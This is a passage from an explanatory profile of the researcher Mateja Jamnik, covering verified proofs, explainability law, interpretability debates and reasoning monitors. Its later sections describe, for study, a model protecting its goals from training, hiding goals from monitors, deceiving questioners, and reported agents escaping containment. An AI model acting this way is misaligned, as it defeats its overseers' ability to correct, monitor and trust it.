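Anyone can see which rule allows each line of a formal proof. But a mathematician may read thousands of such lines without learning why the theorem is true, just as a doctor can't learn why a network predicted cancer by reading a printout of its weights. However, a proof checker has established that the proof is correct, whereas the printout doesn't show whether the prediction is.

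The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows the gap between correctness and understanding. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that a proof had been found and formally verified. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called this a moment of enormous historic significance but expected reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for the problem, under rules based on both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

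Jamnik had endorsed a similar view before these proofs appeared. She helped organise the workshop that led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and Universiteit Leiden (2026) lists her as a co-author. Sixteen people wrote it, so it doesn't represent her views alone. According to the declaration, proofs give both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It warns that formal proofs can mislead when people translate between a computer's version of a concept and their own, a risk the Yang–Mills committee had to guard against five months later. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce, and it holds human authors responsible for correctness.

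These proofs are a problem for the strict claim that people can trust AI only if they understand its answers. A mathematician has good reason to believe a theorem that Lean has checked, even if nobody can follow the proof. But she has to understand the statement, including every definition in it, to know what she is believing. That may be enough if she only wants to use the theorem, but understanding the proof also matters if she wants to prove another one, because the same idea may work there.

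### Why medicine is harder

Formal guarantees also work outside pure mathematics, wherever somebody can say exactly what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues cite chip design, the core of an operating system and software for aircraft components as examples. An engineer can write down what a component must never do and then prove that the program never does it.

Nobody can write rules that define what a tumour looks like in the pixels of a scan. Parts of medicine do have rules, and a program could check whether a recommendation follows from them. Suppose a guideline recommends a certain drug for every tumour larger than 2 centimetres. A network measures a tumour at 2.3 centimetres, and a checker confirms that the drug follows from the guideline. If the tumour is really 1.7 centimetres across, the recommendation is wrong even though the reasoning is valid. The guideline may also be wrong for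 this patient, since it is based on what helped most people in past trials.

A biopsy may later show whether the network was right, and a hospital can collect enough of these results to estimate how often the network is wrong. That error rate is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will be right about the next patient. So combining a network with rules can't give Jamnik's work on cancer treatment the same kind of guarantee as her work on mathematics.

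A concept bottleneck model has the same weak point. A program could verify the formula that turns "irregular edge" into a risk of cancer, but only a person can judge whether the edge in the scan is irregular. A doctor doing this check will probably be far less thorough than Lean, since people corrected few of the wrong concepts in the experiment by Bogani and colleagues.

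## Her position in debates on AI safety and policy

If users check explanations as unevenly as those volunteers did, governments have to decide when to require explanations at all. Jamnik has advised British politicians on AI, serving as Specialist Adviser to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence from July 2017 to April 2018, according to her curriculum vitae. She has advised the NHS Cancer Programme on innovation since 2019. In December 2025 she told Starreveld that she was on the Home Office's science advisory board, with responsibility for AI. That board makes recommendations to ministers on a permanent basis.

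### The House of Lords report

As a specialist adviser, Jamnik assisted the committee but was not a member. The conclusions below are those of its thirteen members, and there is no way to tell which conclusions she shared.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in *AI in the UK* (2018), considered two ways to make a system intelligible. Technical transparency lets experts examine how a company built the system, for instance by reading its source code. They may still be unable to tell why the system made a particular decision, because that also depends on the data. Explainability means that the system can give the information and logic behind its decision. The committee thought explainability would usually be more useful to the public, although different people need different explanations. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a route, while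 a crash investigator needs far more detail.

Some witnesses doubted that explanations were necessary. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia said people already rely on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, which they break into pieces and test. Alan Bundy, who had supervised Jamnik's doctorate, and six Edinburgh colleagues called deep learning's decisions "completely unintelligible" and proposed licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how they work inside.

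The committee took a stricter line, considering it unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying the deployment of deep neural networks. In some safety-critical fields, the committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if they were less accurate. But it opposed AI-specific regulation for the time being and suggested a voluntary code that included intelligibility among its principles.

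"Full and satisfactory" is a difficult standard, since the fullest account of a neural network is a printout of its weights, which no doctor could use. The UK Government objected for different reasons in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). It said that too much emphasis on transparency could discourage development and, in medicine, deny patients an important part of their care. It also said that transparency could be prohibitively difficult for deep learning.

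The health department preferred to work around the black box, for example by showing how much weight an algorithm gives to each input. Two years later, Jamnik and her co-authors showed that a developer can disguise that kind of explanation. The point about patients is harder to answer, because if an opaque network finds tumours that doctors miss, delaying its use will lead to deaths. The choice between accuracy and explainability looks less stark given later results for concept embedding models, which were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but only on image tasks much simpler than medicine.

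### Legal rights to an explanation

In their 2025 lecture, Jamnik and colleagues cite two European laws as reasons to study explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data, and the EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| Provision | Who may use it | What they may demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 13 | People who give an organisation their data | Notice of automated decisions and "meaningful information about the logic involved", without having to ask | The organisation that controls the data |
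| GDPR Article 15 | People whose data an organisation holds | The same information, on request | The organisation that controls the data |
| GDPR Article 22 | People facing a significant decision that a machine takes alone | Not to be subject to such a decision, with exceptions such as explicit consent | The organisation that controls the data |
| AI Act Article 86 | People whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms, in their view | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system |

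If a bank's software turns down a loan application, the GDPR lets the applicant ask for the logic behind the refusal and, in most cases, for a person to review it. These rules on automated decisions may not apply if an employee makes the decision with the software's score as one consideration among several. Michael Veale, then a researcher at University College London, warned the Lords committee about this gap because few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Jamnik's group mostly builds tools that leave the decision to a doctor, so the rules could easily fail to cover the doctor's patients.

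Article 86 narrows the gap, since it also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. But it applies only to systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Most diagnostic software comes under separate rules for medical devices, so a patient whose tumour the mammogram network missed would probably have no claim under Article 86. Anyone relying on British law alone would also have no claim, because the EU passed the Act after Britain left.

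Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Whether anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 in December 2026 depends on how that postponement affects it.

### What she has said about safety

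Jamnik made her clearest public statement on regulation in an interview with Starreveld. Asked about Europe's prospects in AI, she said that "we can lead where AI is going in terms of regulation and safety" and also pointed to Europe's fundamental research and ease of collaboration. She didn't name a law she supports or define safety. Her other remarks on safety in the interview concern the lack of correctness guarantees.

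Many researchers use "AI safety" more broadly, to include the danger that people will lose control of very capable systems. Jamnik's views on catastrophic risk and loss of control are unknown. She doesn't discuss either in the 2025 interview or the lecture slides, and no record has come to light of what she said on a Cambridge Union panel called "Is AI a Threat?" on 23 February 2021. In 2018 the Lords committee judged AI's real risks to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, but that was its members' view and not necessarily hers.

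### Looking inside trained models

Jamnik's work can be compared with research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Professor Mateja Jamnik*, a profile from the Cambridge policy network CSaP, states that her research aims to "humanise computer thinking". Her group's concept models start with properties that people already have words for, and the neural network learns to use them.

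Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with a trained network and work out what its internal parts compute. Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, want to understand these mechanisms well enough to meet practical goals. Researchers don't have to rebuild the model or label concepts, but the model's parts may not match any human idea.

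In October 2026, how often neurons match single concepts became a matter of public dispute. Neurons are units in a network that each combine their inputs into a single number. Researchers had long thought that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Their best-known example, in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated ideas into the same ones.

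Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. He works at the AI company Goodfire and had helped establish the view he now rejects. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he contends that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counted the two directions separately. He estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. He argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed them from a single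 one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on which weak responses count and what qualifies as one job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because a researcher may know what most neurons respond to and still have no idea how they combine to produce a plan.

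Later work supports part of Cammarata's claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. A neuron's description can be as misleading as the name of a concept in one of Jamnik's models.

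Size is another difficulty. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued that only a few neurons matter at any moment. When they kept the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model they tested and switched off the rest, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest. Even if every neuron were readable, an explanation of a larger model's answer would have more parts, perhaps too many for a person to take in.

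The subject also takes up more of Jamnik's course than it used to. In the 2025 slides it was one of six kinds of method. For 2025–26, Jamnik and colleagues gave it two of the ten lectures, one of them on "progress and limits", and one of the three practicals. One of the papers they suggest for projects combines the two approaches by discovering concepts automatically and then building a concept bottleneck from them. Since several people designed the course, the change may reflect developments in the field or her colleagues' views as much as any change in her own.

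### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than neurons. Suppose developers train a model by rewarding some of its actions, which makes similar actions more likely in later versions. The model writes that it will choose a certain answer so that later versions keep a goal it believes the developers want. Even if that goal is harmless, a model with a bad goal could protect its own goal the same way.

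The developers would learn something from the written reasoning that they might not learn from the model's actions alone. A model that behaves well because that is its task can look the same from outside as one that behaves well to protect its goals. The two could behave differently later if the developers tried to change those goals.

A model's written explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its decision. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend questioning AI systems and note that people also make up reasons after the fact. They concede that a system could pass such questioning and still be deceiving its questioner.

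In a more direct test, similar to a concept intervention, researchers can change a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes as the new step implies, it probably depends partly on the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may not affect it.

People monitoring a language model have good reason to investigate a worrying passage, but the absence of such passages is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Punishing the model for them in training could make matters worse, because the model could stop writing about its goals but still act on them, much as the disguised networks in Jamnik's 2020 paper still seemed to use gender.

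### Whether her approach could help with general-purpose models

Her approach could reduce these risks most directly by making general-purpose models unnecessary for some decisions. A hospital can classify scans with a concept model built for that job. The model turns an image into an answer but can't browse the internet or make plans, and a doctor can correct the concepts it uses.

Other jobs need an AI agent that acts on its own. *Media Monitor* mentions a summer of revelations about agents that had escaped containment and caused disruption online, often without their companies noticing. Although Jamnik hasn't proposed it, a company could put a concept model between an agent and the outside world. The model would examine every proposed action and predict concepts such as "sends data outside the company" or "uses a password nobody supplied". A rule-based program would then block the action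 or refer it to a person, who could correct a wrong concept. This would combine the two main strands of Jamnik's research, and it could stop a harmful action without anyone having to discover the agent's aims. It would fail whenever the concept model misjudged an action or the agent did harm in a way nobody had listed.

A general-purpose model that does all its own reasoning through named concepts would be much harder to build. Telling birds apart already took 112 concepts, and nobody could write a complete list for a model that may write software and discuss contract law on the same day. Another AI system could suggest and label the concepts, but Debole and colleagues found that accurate models built this way don't necessarily have good concepts. Letting extra information through, as concept embedding models do, would restore accuracy but could also let the model follow a plan that no concept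 describes. Even with a good list, people would have to check the concepts as the model worked, and an agent may take thousands of steps. The volunteers left most wrong concepts uncorrected with only ten items each to judge.

Jamnik told Starreveld that it makes no sense for academics to work with huge computations and datasets, because they can't compete with companies like OpenAI. She considers it a success when industry takes up an academic idea and scales it, as she says companies have done with neurosymbolic solvers. A serious trial of concept models at the frontier would probably depend on those companies too.

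Mechanistic interpretability might make up for the missing list. If Cammarata is right, general-purpose models already contain units that people can name. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers would still have to check that each name fits, that the neuron carries nothing else important, and that changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour as expected. Jamnik's group has spent years on the same checks for concepts, and its experience with image models suggests that many plausible names will fail them.
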